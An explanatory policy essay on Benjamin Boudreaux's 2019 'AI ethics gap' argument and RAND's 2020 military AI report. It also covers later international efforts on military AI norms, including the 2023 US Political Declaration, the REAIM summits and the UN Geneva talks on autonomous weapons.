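# Benjamin Boudreaux on international norms and US–China dialogue on military AI

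## Boudreaux's 2019 argument about an "AI ethics gap"

Benjamin Boudreaux is a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit institute best known for its work for the US Department of Defense. He has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Berkeley, and before joining RAND he was a diplomat in the State Department's cyber policy office. There he worked to promote security, stability and human rights in cyberspace, according to Poynter's biographical page, *Benjamin Boudreaux*. Governments had already made non-binding promises about responsible behavior in cyberspace. He now studies the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and teaches ethics at RAND's graduate school.

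Boudreaux (2019), in a short RAND commentary titled *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?*, responded to the worry that American scruples about AI would give an advantage to countries with fewer of them. He argued that the United States should explore practical safety arrangements with China and Russia, because all three have reason to fear weapons that fail, spread or start a war by accident.

Military AI covers much more than the "killer robots" that dominate public argument about it. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) include software that sorts drone video, translates documents, plans supplies, defends networks and suggests options to commanders. Such software can contribute to killing indirectly. For example, an algorithm picks a target out of intelligence data, the recommendation goes up the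 chain of command, and the officer who orders the strike may not know that the recommendation came from a machine.

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. In military terms, a human "in the loop" must approve each use of force, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The engineering difference can be very small. Operators of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based missile defense system, can switch between the two arrangements by pushing a button.

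### Norms and confidence-building measures

A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and it need not be legally binding. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as sharing information, giving notice or agreeing on procedures, that rivals take to avoid misreading each other or fighting by accident.

The standard example is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972. In the late 1960s their warships had bumped one another, and ships and aircraft on both sides had made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activity.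 The two sides report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules are working.

The agreement covered only how the two navies behaved near each other and did not limit their size or weapons. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was not a neutral source, but other governments evidently saw some value in the model. European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind with Moscow. The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to naval staffs running it as a practical discussion, away from political attention.

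### The setting in 2018

Military AI became a matter of great-power rivalry quite suddenly, a change the Belfer Center at Harvard traces to 2017. That April, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed its use of machine learning. In July, China published a national AI plan, and a few months later Vladimir Putin said leadership in AI would decide global dominance.

Project Maven applied commercial image recognition to American drone video because there was more footage than the available staff could watch. Within six months analysts were using it in the campaign against the Islamic State. Google was a contractor, and more than 4,000 of its employees reportedly signed a letter asking the company to promise never to "build warfare technology". In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons whose main purpose is to injure people,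 though it did not give up all military work. Kuzma and Wester, two writers on defense, wrote in *Economics Sure, but Don’t Forget Ethics with Artificial Intelligence* that the rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley was endangering national security.

The Pentagon also had a written policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, from 2012. The version in force in 2018 required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon also had to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request human input. The directive did not forbid autonomous weapons, and Morgan and colleagues found the word "appropriate" too vague to settle much. The policy did restrain the Pentagon, but less than talk of an ethical handicap would suggest.

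In 2014, states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983 that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The discussions became more formal in 2017. At the August 2018 meeting, Austria, Brazil and Chile pushed to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed new legal instruments. That the United States and Russia both opposed binding law does not fit well with the idea that the United States is more scrupulous than its rivals.

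### From the "missile gap" to the "ethics gap"

Boudreaux begins with warnings from members of Congress, the military and prominent technologists that the United States might lose an AI arms race. He accepts that China had already moved ahead in some uses of AI. He then recalls the Cold War fear of a "missile gap", that the Soviet Union had gained military superiority in missiles, and similar fears about bombers and space. He uses "ethics gap" to describe the latest of these fears, that the United States could lose ground because it faces a higher ethical hurdle than its adversaries when it develops and uses military AI.

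Boudreaux acknowledges that there is evidence for the fear. American industry considered supporting the military a patriotic duty during the Cold War, whereas Google's staff had just forced the company out of Project Maven. China was pursuing applications that Americans might consider unethical, such as a government system for scoring citizens. The US military was following stricter and more open rules than its rivals. Boudreaux writes that, judging by these facts alone, the gap is widening.

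Boudreaux points out that the Cold War gaps proved illusory in hindsight, but he does not say the same of the ethics gap. Unlike a missile gap, which better intelligence can settle by counting missiles, an ethics gap combines two claims, that the United States accepts more restraint and that this restraint puts it at a military disadvantage. Boudreaux largely accepts the first claim and disputes the second.

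To do so, he divides the risks of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic ones. Ethical risks concern wrongs done to people, operational risks concern systems that do not work as intended, and strategic risks concern the effects on war and peace between states. The commentary gives only a few examples of each. Morgan and colleagues set out the same three classes in full in a study they delivered to the Air Force in October 2018 but could not publish until 2020.

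| Class | Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Law of armed conflict | A weapon fails to tell civilians from fighters, or cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain |
| Ethical | Accountability and moral responsibility | Nobody answers for a wrongful killing |
| Ethical | Human dignity | A machine with no moral judgment decides that a person will die |
| Ethical | Human rights and privacy | Governments use the same tools to watch and censor their own people |
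| Operational | Trust and reliability | Operators trust a system too little to use it properly, or too much to notice its mistakes |
| Operational | Hacking, data poisoning and adversarial attacks | An enemy breaks in, corrupts the training data or tricks the software |
| Operational | Accidents and emergent risks | Complex systems interact in ways that no test revealed |
| Strategic | Thresholds | Leaders resort to force more readily because fewer of their own soldiers are in danger |
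| Strategic | Escalation management | Fighting at machine speed leaves no time for diplomacy |
| Strategic | Proliferation | Cheap and capable weapons reach terrorists |
| Strategic | Strategic stability | AI that can find hidden nuclear launchers tempts a state to strike first |

Boudreaux argues that Washington and its rivals disagree mostly about the ethical class. China and Russia also care about the other two, since it is "not in their interests to build uncontrollable or proliferating systems" that might destabilize their own regimes. This narrows the gap and leaves room for dialogue. He suggests borrowing from Cold War negotiations and exploring confidence-building measures, which could cover robust standards for testing and evaluating AI systems and more openness about weapons reviews, the legal checks by which a state decides whether a new weapon can be used within the law of armed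 conflict.

The classes overlap more than this suggests. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the error is an operational failure and quite possibly a legal and moral wrong too, and Morgan and colleagues concede that many risks could belong to more than one class. The overlap supports Boudreaux's argument to a degree, because work on reliability would spare some civilians even if the parties never discussed ethics. But a reliable weapon does what its commander wants, so better testing would not protect the people in a city the commander wants to bombard.

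### Ethics as an advantage

Boudreaux's second reply to the fear that ethical limits will handicap the United States is that ethical conduct is a source of American strength, whatever China and Russia do. He says it sustains public support at home and the legitimacy of military action, especially now that ordinary people can find details of operations that once stayed hidden. It could also help the military work with technology companies and attract AI specialists, and it could draw in like-minded countries in Europe and elsewhere.

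Project Maven illustrates the point about companies well, since the Pentagon lost Google, a capable contractor, because Google's staff objected. But better conduct by the Pentagon might not have kept Google. The employees' letter asked the company to stay out of the business of war altogether, and no Pentagon code of ethics could meet that demand. Other firms, such as Palantir, went on developing AI for the military without the same apparent qualms. A reputation for restraint probably wins over undecided engineers but does little to persuade those who object to weapons as such.

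Boudreaux also claims that the ethical worries about AI "reflect real humanitarian values that matter deeply". This claim relies on the philosopher's distinction between what is useful and what is good in itself. The distinction matters to the argument because if ethics were important only for bringing allies and recruits, a government could drop it whenever it stopped bringing them. Boudreaux expects that these values and military advantage mostly will not conflict, but leaves open how much disadvantage the United States should accept if they do.

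### From shared fears to shared information

The premise that every military wants reliable weapons is easy to believe. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that humans were in the loop both times but did not understand what the system was doing (CNAS 2026). After the second incident the military effectively took Patriot offline, without a treaty requiring it or a rival pressing for it.

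A state that fears its own weapons will misfire can test them at home without telling anyone. Cooperation makes sense only if each side cares whether the other side's weapons work, and enemies have mixed interests here. In wartime, a state benefits when its opponent's missile misses. The shared interest is strongest short of war, when armed machines operate close together and one malfunction could start a conflict. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical case in the South China Sea, where China has deployed uncrewed ships and aircraft and an American carrier group arrives with its own. CNAS (2021) likewise bases its case for confidence-building measures on all countries' interest in preventing inadvertent war, and calls the measures "not a panacea". Boudreaux's inference therefore holds up better for the strategic risks than for the operational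 ones, although the first of his two proposals, on testing, most directly addresses the operational ones.

Even where the interest is real, acting on it means revealing something to a rival. A government could publish its testing procedures with little risk, but a rival would learn only what the rules are, not whether anyone follows them. Test results would be more convincing, but they would also show an enemy where the system fails. Morgan and colleagues recognize that much of the research is classified and that outside monitors cannot see into software. Governments cannot watch a rival's laboratory as navies could watch each other's ships in 1972, when an American captain could see from the bridge that a Soviet destroyer had come too close, and both sides could bring the incident to the annual meeting.

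Openness about weapons reviews raises a further problem. Such a review assesses whether a weapon is lawful, so it mainly addresses ethical risks, and Boudreaux admits that the parties disagree about those. He may have had in mind that a good review also assesses whether a weapon is predictable, but he does not say so.

Competition also discourages disclosure. A government can sincerely want reliable weapons and still field them early because it fears that its rival will. Boudreaux's commentary ends by warning of this kind of "race to the bottom". In late 2023 he told the magazine Undark, for its article *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, that AI systems were "brittle and unreliable". He also said the United States was under pressure not to act "in a more restrictive way than its adversaries", which reflected the same fear he had tried to calm in 2019.

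A more modest proposal than either of his could follow the sea agreement, which regulated what ships and aircraft did near each other but not how they were built or tested. A similar arrangement for AI would cover how uncrewed vessels and aircraft behave around the other side's forces and when each side gives notice that it is sending them. A rival can at least partly observe this conduct. Boudreaux offered testing standards and weapons reviews only as examples, so his argument is compatible with such an arrangement.

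## The 2020 RAND report on treaties, confidence-building measures and political pledges

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence: Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World*, a RAND study, has seven authors, with Boudreaux listed second after Forrest Morgan. The US Air Force's director for intelligence and surveillance resources commissioned it. The research ran from October 2017 to September 2018, before Boudreaux's commentary. Morgan and colleagues warn in the preface that expert and public opinion may have shifted by the time RAND published the study in 2020. The conclusions are those of all seven authors and can't be attributed to Boudreaux alone.

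The Air Force wanted to know, among other things, whether ethical or cultural limits gave the United States, China or Russia a weakness that an opponent could exploit. The team found no specific weakness of this kind in any of the three. This supports Boudreaux's doubts about an "ethics gap" only slightly, because militaries had little experience with fully autonomous weapons in 2018.

### The interviews and the survey

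The team interviewed 29 experts, 24 of them with a fixed set of questions and five informally. Of the 24, 17 were experts on AI, five on China and four on Russia, with some overlap. They could not agree on what AI is. The benefit they named most often was faster decisions, and the most common risk was decisions made too fast. Eleven worried that machines would make decisions that should be made by people. The interviews are a reasonable guide to what American specialists feared at the time, but they included too few experts on China and Russia to establish what those governments intended.

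The survey asked people in the United States how far they agreed with 26 statements about AI in war. The team recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each $0.71 for about ten minutes' work. The main text reports about 2,500 respondents, but the appendix reports 2,047 responses. The team analyzed 1,586 of these after removing the fastest, the slowest and those that looked careless.

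| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53% | 22% |
| The US military may keep investing in AI | 63% | 16% |
| It may use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17% | almost 70% |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% |

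The last two statements differ only in whether the enemy has autonomous weapons, and support was 27 percentage points higher for the one in which it does. At least a fifth of respondents must have favored both a ban and matching an enemy's autonomous weapons. These views are compatible, since a person can want everyone to give up a weapon and still refuse to be the only one without it.

The survey sample overrepresented Democrats (44 percent, against 31 percent of the population) and people with a four-year degree (53 percent, against 30 percent). Democrats favored a ban more than Republicans did and were less willing to match an enemy, so a representative sample would probably have shown slightly less support for a ban and slightly more for matching.

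### Three international options

Morgan and colleagues considered three things that states could do together: sign a treaty, adopt confidence-building measures, or make a political commitment, which is a public pledge with no legal force.

The 2020 RAND report described a treaty as unlikely in the near term. Most of the states that wanted one lacked advanced militaries, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia held that the existing law of war was enough. The report also expressed doubt that anyone could check whether the parties were complying.

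The report suggests starting confidence-building measures with weapons reviews and testing standards, as Boudreaux's commentary does. It gives a better reason than the commentary for expecting rivals to care about weapons reviews. It cites guidance from Article 36, a British organization, under which a review would check whether a weapon is predictable and reliable and whether a person can intervene in time. Even a commander who cares nothing for ethics wants to know these things. The authors hoped a formal agreement might follow if enough governments endorsed such standards.

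Under a political commitment, national leaders would declare that they will develop and use military AI only on certain conditions, for example that humans make the final decision to use lethal force. France and Germany favored such a declaration, but in 2017 the US delegation in Geneva supported neither a declaration nor a treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks. The RAND team was therefore more open to the idea than the US government, which changed its position with the Political Declaration of 2023. The team conceded that such pledges are "easily made and easily abandoned", but considered them useful because they could lead states to confidence-building measures.

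### What became of the cyber norms

The model for the political commitment was a set of 11 voluntary norms for how states act in cyberspace, Boudreaux's former field. A group of government experts at the UN agreed on the norms in 2015, and the General Assembly then endorsed them. Among other things, states should not, under these norms, attack critical civilian infrastructure or let others use their territory for malicious cyber activity.

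States have often ignored these norms. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that they "frequently have been honoured in the breach" and points to malware that states have evidently planted in adversaries' power grids and water systems. Yet UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus in July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent forum to promote them, the Global Mechanism. At its first substantive session, in July 2026, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. The norms remain voluntary, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that the forum's consensus rule in effect gives every state a veto.

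Governments kept repeating the pledge while some of them broke it. This is arguably worse than abandoning it, which the RAND team had feared they might do, because a state that renounces a promise at least warns the others.

The hope that pledges lead to practical steps was better borne out. Since May 2024 the UN has had a directory of diplomats and technical experts whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. But it took nine years, and the norms may not be the reason it exists, since Meyer says states had seen a need for confidence-building measures from the beginning.

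### Why an inspector could not verify a ban

One of the cases the RAND team wrote for its interviews shows why a ban would be so hard to verify. It concerns a missile that attacks air defense radars. An operator picks a target area, and the missile circles there for a long time, searching for radars. Normally a person must approve each target, but the missile also has an autonomous mode in which it attacks any air defense radar it finds in the area.

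The team described three uses of this missile. In the first, it hunts for radars at a large military base several miles from civilian buildings, and a person approves each attack. In the second, it loses contact with the pilots who sent it and switches to autonomous attack. The third is the same as the second, except that homes and schools are close to the base.

If a treaty banned the autonomous mode but allowed the other, an inspector who opened the missile would find the same engine, sensor and warhead in both modes. A demonstration in which a person approved the target would be honest, because the missile does work this way as long as the radio link holds. Even if the owner let the inspector read all the software, which is hard to imagine between rivals, the inspector would learn only how the missile was set that day, and the owner could install an update the next morning.

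Evidence from the battlefield would not help much either, since a wrecked radar looks the same whether a person or a computer chose it as a target. Morgan and colleagues compare this with chemical weapons, whose use governments can dispute even when there is physical evidence. They expect a weapon's level of autonomy to leave very little evidence.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by banning every missile that circles in search of radars, since an inspector can recognize the missile itself. But the ban would also cover the version that a person controls, and the militaries that value that version would almost certainly refuse to agree.

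A shared testing standard would be easier to agree on because it does not depend on knowing which mode a military uses in war. It could require each country to test how often the missile mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, and whether the missile stays inside the area its operator set. The authors recommend limits on how long and how far an autonomous weapon may travel without human direction, and the standard could include those limits. It could also cover lost contact, for example by requiring the missile to abandon its mission when the link fails. That rule would be valuable in a crisis because, under the design in the RAND case, an enemy who jams the link to protect its radars would switch the missile to autonomous attack.

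The authors point out that testers cannot try out every condition, because militaries want AI partly for its ability to act in conditions that nobody predicted. A good test result also would not prove that the missile used in war runs the same software that passed. Nor can any test settle whether a commander should use the missile next to a school, because that depends on how much danger to civilians the commander may accept.

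### China's proposed ban

In its public statements, China was more willing to accept limits than the United States or Russia. At the Geneva talks in April 2018, its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, modeled on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which lobbies for a treaty banning such weapons, listed China among the 26 states that supported one.

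But China proposed to ban only the use of these weapons, which would leave every country free to develop and build them. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the announcement.

China's definition narrowed the ban much further. It gave five basic characteristics of an autonomous weapon, and Morgan and colleagues took it that a weapon would need all of them to count. The anti-radar missile would not qualify, even after it has lost contact with its pilots:

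| China's criterion | Meaning | Does the missile meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguable, since a person chose the target area |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes, while the link is down |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | No, since it attacks only radars |
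| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No, unless its designers add this ability |

The authors also concluded that the ban would probably not affect any weapon that China or the United States had or was planning. The Aegis missile defense system, for example, would not be banned even in its most automatic setting, because its crew can still stop it. They knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapon, but China was developing stealth drones that might be able to fire without human permission when communications fail. The definition remained central to China's position. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, China (2022) called it the key to negotiating any practical control measure.

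The authors could not tell whether Beijing sincerely feared such weapons or wanted credit for supporting a ban that would require it to give up nothing. The definition is compatible with both motives. It describes a machine that nobody can stop and that learns to do things its makers did not expect, the sort of weapon Boudreaux thinks an authoritarian government would fear. If so, China's proposal is modest evidence for his claim that Beijing cares about losing control, but no evidence that it would accept limits on weapons it can control.

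The authors also examined China's record on earlier arms treaties. China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and it produces both openly. It joined the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and its compliance, poor at first, improved over time. After signing the protocol on blinding lasers, it stopped producing a laser that caused permanent blindness, though Chinese developers later brought out laser rifles that reportedly blind people only temporarily. The authors infer that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty, but admit that nobody can know what it would have done otherwise. Governments also tend to sign the treaties they find easiest to keep, which may explain some of the restraint.

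On this basis they argue that the United States has "little to lose" by negotiating with China on a ban, because American policy was already stricter than the Chinese proposal and American negotiators could try to bring the definition closer to the Pentagon's. They also see a competitive advantage in a commitment to review new weapons. China had almost no legal review of new weapons, so the commitment would burden its weapons programs more than American ones. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, so weapons reviews are a less promising place to start than the authors suggest. The argument also holds only while the talks stay close to China's definition, because many other states in Geneva wanted a much broader ban that would have constrained the United States.

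### Reducing risk and matching escalation

In the study's final recommendations, Morgan and colleagues advise the Pentagon to follow the Geneva talks, coordinate policy with allies and, together with the State Department, explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia. They do not recommend negotiating a treaty. They propose starting the confidence-building measures with interests that all three countries share, such as safety standards, testing and keeping these weapons away from terrorists. The United States could approach the other governments through the UN or directly.

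This is the last of six recommendations. The first is to prepare American forces for a world full of military AI, in which the United States "must stay at the forefront". A country can do both, as the American and Soviet navies showed when they agreed on rules at sea and kept building ships. The authors' position on full autonomy is harder to reconcile with risk reduction. They want a human to approve each use of lethal force in most cases, but if an adversary starts using fully autonomous weapons, they say American forces "should be able to match this escalation" within the law of armed conflict.

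Another case from the interviews shows why they thought so. An enemy invades an American ally with armed ground vehicles that fire on their own. The American vehicles need human permission to fire, so they react more slowly and take heavy losses. A software change would solve the problem. Most commanders would surely want to make it, and judging by the survey, most of the public would support them. Being able to match such weapons may also discourage an enemy from using them first.

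The policy's weakness is that it depends on knowing what the enemy has done, which the authors say may be difficult in any particular engagement. An American officer who sees enemy vehicles react very fast might wrongly conclude that no human is approving their shots. If China followed the same policy, each side could remove human approval, mistakenly believing that the other had done so first. Testing standards would not prevent this. A direct line between commanders might, but during a battle neither side would have much reason to believe the other.

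As a safeguard, the authors say every such weapon must have an override that lets commanders intervene promptly. Yet they define a fully autonomous weapon as one in whose attacks the operator cannot intervene, so a weapon with such an override would not be fully autonomous by their definition. An override could stop a ground vehicle that still has a working radio link, but it could not stop the anti-radar missile after the link has failed.

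## The 2023 Political Declaration and the multilateral talks since

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was the kind of political commitment that the RAND team had described and that American diplomats had declined to support in 2017. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, wrote it, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. Boudreaux does not appear to have commented publicly on the Declaration, so the assessments below are other people's.

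Much of the declaration's text came from rules the Pentagon already applied to itself. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of earlier Pentagon and NATO documents. Washington could therefore ask other countries to adopt its standards while changing little in its own forces.

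### From the February draft to the November text

The February version had twelve points. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, pointed out that the United States was the only signatory to a supposedly multilateral document. The State Department revised the text and relaunched it in November with ten measures.

The revision removed a clause in the February version that called on states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the wording came from a paper that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had submitted to a conference on nuclear non-proliferation in August 2022. Depp had expected states to agree on this norm easily, because no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear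 launches. Kahn (2024) notes the removal in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* but does not give a reason for it.

Removing the nuclear clause changed little for the states that signed, because Britain and France had already made that promise separately and most of the other endorsers have no nuclear weapons. But the clause covered a subject that might have interested China and Russia. It was also the closest clause to the RAND team's example of a political commitment, which was that humans make the final decision to use lethal force.

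A second change concerned human judgment. The February draft called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. The phrase comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In the November text, personnel must instead exercise "appropriate care", and judgment appears only in the measure on training. Neither phrase would require a person to approve each attack.

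Apart from a general promise to adopt the principles and the call for appropriate care, the November measures are these:

| Subject | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Law | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI lawfully, and consider using it to protect civilians better |
| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems |
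| Bias | Act to minimize unintended bias |
| Auditing | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defense staff can inspect |
| Training | Teach users and approving officers what a system can and cannot do, so that they do not trust it too readily |
| Defined uses | Give each system an explicit purpose and design it for that purpose |
| Testing | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning remain safe |
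| Safeguards | Prepare for failures, for example by being able to switch off a system that misbehaves |

The measures on legal reviews and testing match the two confidence-building measures that both Boudreaux and the RAND report proposed, and the one on safeguards resembles the report's proposed override for commanders. But Boudreaux had asked for more openness about reviews, and the Declaration provides very little of it. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the auditing measure gives no access to anyone outside a state's own defense establishment. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each government decides what is appropriate. Each government also chooses its own tests,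 so there is no shared standard.

A government could endorse the Declaration and still keep the autonomous mode of the anti-radar missile from the RAND interviews, provided that lawyers had reviewed it, senior officials had overseen it, engineers had tested it and its operators understood it. Nobody could switch the missile off after the radio link failed, but the Declaration mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. The government could choose another, such as a time limit on the search.

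### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023, from 31 countries by Kahn's count and 32 by Steene and Jenks's. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's launch statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), listed 45 states besides the United States. Kahn puts the total at 49 by January 2024, and the University of Pennsylvania puts it at 58 by 27 November 2024.

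Most early endorsers were American allies in Europe and Asia, but Libya, Malawi and Singapore also joined. Norway, a NATO member, had not signed by March 2024, as Lawfare noted. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on the November 2024 list.

### Arguments for and against the Declaration

Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the Declaration the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI. It covers every military use of AI, including intelligence and logistics, whereas talks in Geneva had dealt only with autonomous weapons. Kahn compares it to Cold War measures such as the Washington–Moscow hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement, each of which dealt with one narrow part of a larger danger and reinforced the others. Kahn thinks the Declaration reduces risk by making governments' intentions clearer and encouraging them to field reliable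 systems.

The point about reliability holds even if rivals don't endorse the Declaration. If American drones malfunction less often near Chinese ships, both countries are safer. Clarifying intentions is harder, because a rival has to believe what it hears, and Chinese officers can't observe compliance with the Declaration as they can with the rules at sea. The Declaration is therefore better understood as a pledge that might lead to confidence-building measures than as such a measure itself. Kahn calls it a starting point that still needs some way to measure progress.

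Campaigners for a treaty were much harsher. An official at Stop Killer Robots called the February draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The Arms Control Association's milder *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) describes the plan as a welcome signal but too weak a response to the risks. The Declaration has no inspections or penalties, and a government can stop complying without telling anyone.

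Depp replies that the United States, Russia and China had already held up a treaty, that a norm does not prevent a later one, and that norms can keep pace with the technology better. These points have some merit, but the first is a weak defense of the United States, which was itself helping to hold up the treaty. The lack of inspections is a reason not to rely on the Declaration, but a weaker reason to prefer a treaty, because the RAND team's doubts about verification apply to both. Even the simpler nuclear promise is hard to verify, as War on the Rocks points out. A treaty would add a legal obligation, which would make a breach more serious but no easier to detect.

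Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, argued from the other side that the United States should not accept limits that international law does not require and that could hamper its commanders. Depp answers that a weapon with unintended behavior or undue bias is not useful anyway, which is close to Boudreaux's argument about operational risks. This answer works for testing but less well for safeguards that slow a weapon down, as the human approval requirement did in the RAND team's case of the armed ground vehicles.

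The most serious objection to the declaration is that China and Russia have not joined it. Kahn replies that broad membership matters because AI will spread quickly to many militaries, not only those of the great powers. That is a good reason to include countries such as Malawi, but Boudreaux was worried about an accidental war between great powers.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Hague meeting was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced its own non-binding document, separate from the American Declaration.

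| Summit | Document | Governments in support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | List of more concrete policies | 35 | No | No |

China's support in 2023 shows that it was willing to sign a multilateral statement on military AI, though this one required very little. Governments promised to continue the discussion and invited one another to write national strategies. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not sign, and the organizers had not invited Russia.

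The Seoul Blueprint restored the nuclear clause that Washington had dropped from the Declaration. It included human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). About 100 countries attended the Seoul talks and 60 adopted the Blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China attended but did not adopt it.

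At A Coruña, only 35 of 85 countries signed the document. It covered risk assessments, testing, training and human oversight, but some arrangements applied only "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told ThePrint that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Canada, France, Germany and Britain signed, as did Ukraine, which was at war, so the text was evidently acceptable to some countries with serious militaries.

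The American refusal came under the Trump administration, whose view of the 2023 Declaration is unclear. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* describes the Declaration's work of helping other militaries as "previously done" and suggests that middle powers take it over through the summits. But in October 2025 the administration's representative in Geneva said that the United States stood by its 2022 nuclear commitment with Britain and France, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

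Middle powers could continue the talks without the United States and China, and smaller militaries might get useful training as a result. But this would do little to reduce the risk of an accident between American and Chinese forces.

### The United Nations and the Geneva talks

Talks on autonomous weapons also continued under the CCW. In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles, but in the following years they could not agree on a definition of the weapons or on whether to aim for a treaty. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

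At the May 2023 session, the chair proposed that people using an autonomous weapon should be able, "where feasible", to interrupt or disable it. According to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the United States and Britain objected that the law of war does not require this. Yet six months later both endorsed the Declaration, which includes a measure on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. They were willing to support the practice as voluntary policy but not in a text that might become law. Because a political commitment is not legally binding, it can go further than a treaty, but it is also easier to abandon.

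Russia objected to different parts of the chair's draft, those on responsible command, predictability and reliability. It said that these were matters for each state and needed no common standard. This is awkward for Boudreaux's argument because, although Russia may well want reliable weapons, in Geneva it did not want other countries to help define reliability.

Frustrated with the consensus rule, Austria and other states took the subject of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. On 1 November 2023, the day Harris announced the Declaration's first endorsers, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The United States voted in favor, on condition that the text named the Geneva group as the main forum. The resolution only asked the UN secretary-general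 to collect governments' views and write a report, so voting for it committed governments to little. The Assembly passed further resolutions on the subject in 2024 and 2025.

In November 2023, the parties agreed in Geneva to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair turned these elements into a draft that went through repeated revisions. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, the 128 parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China had long called a definition the key to any agreement.

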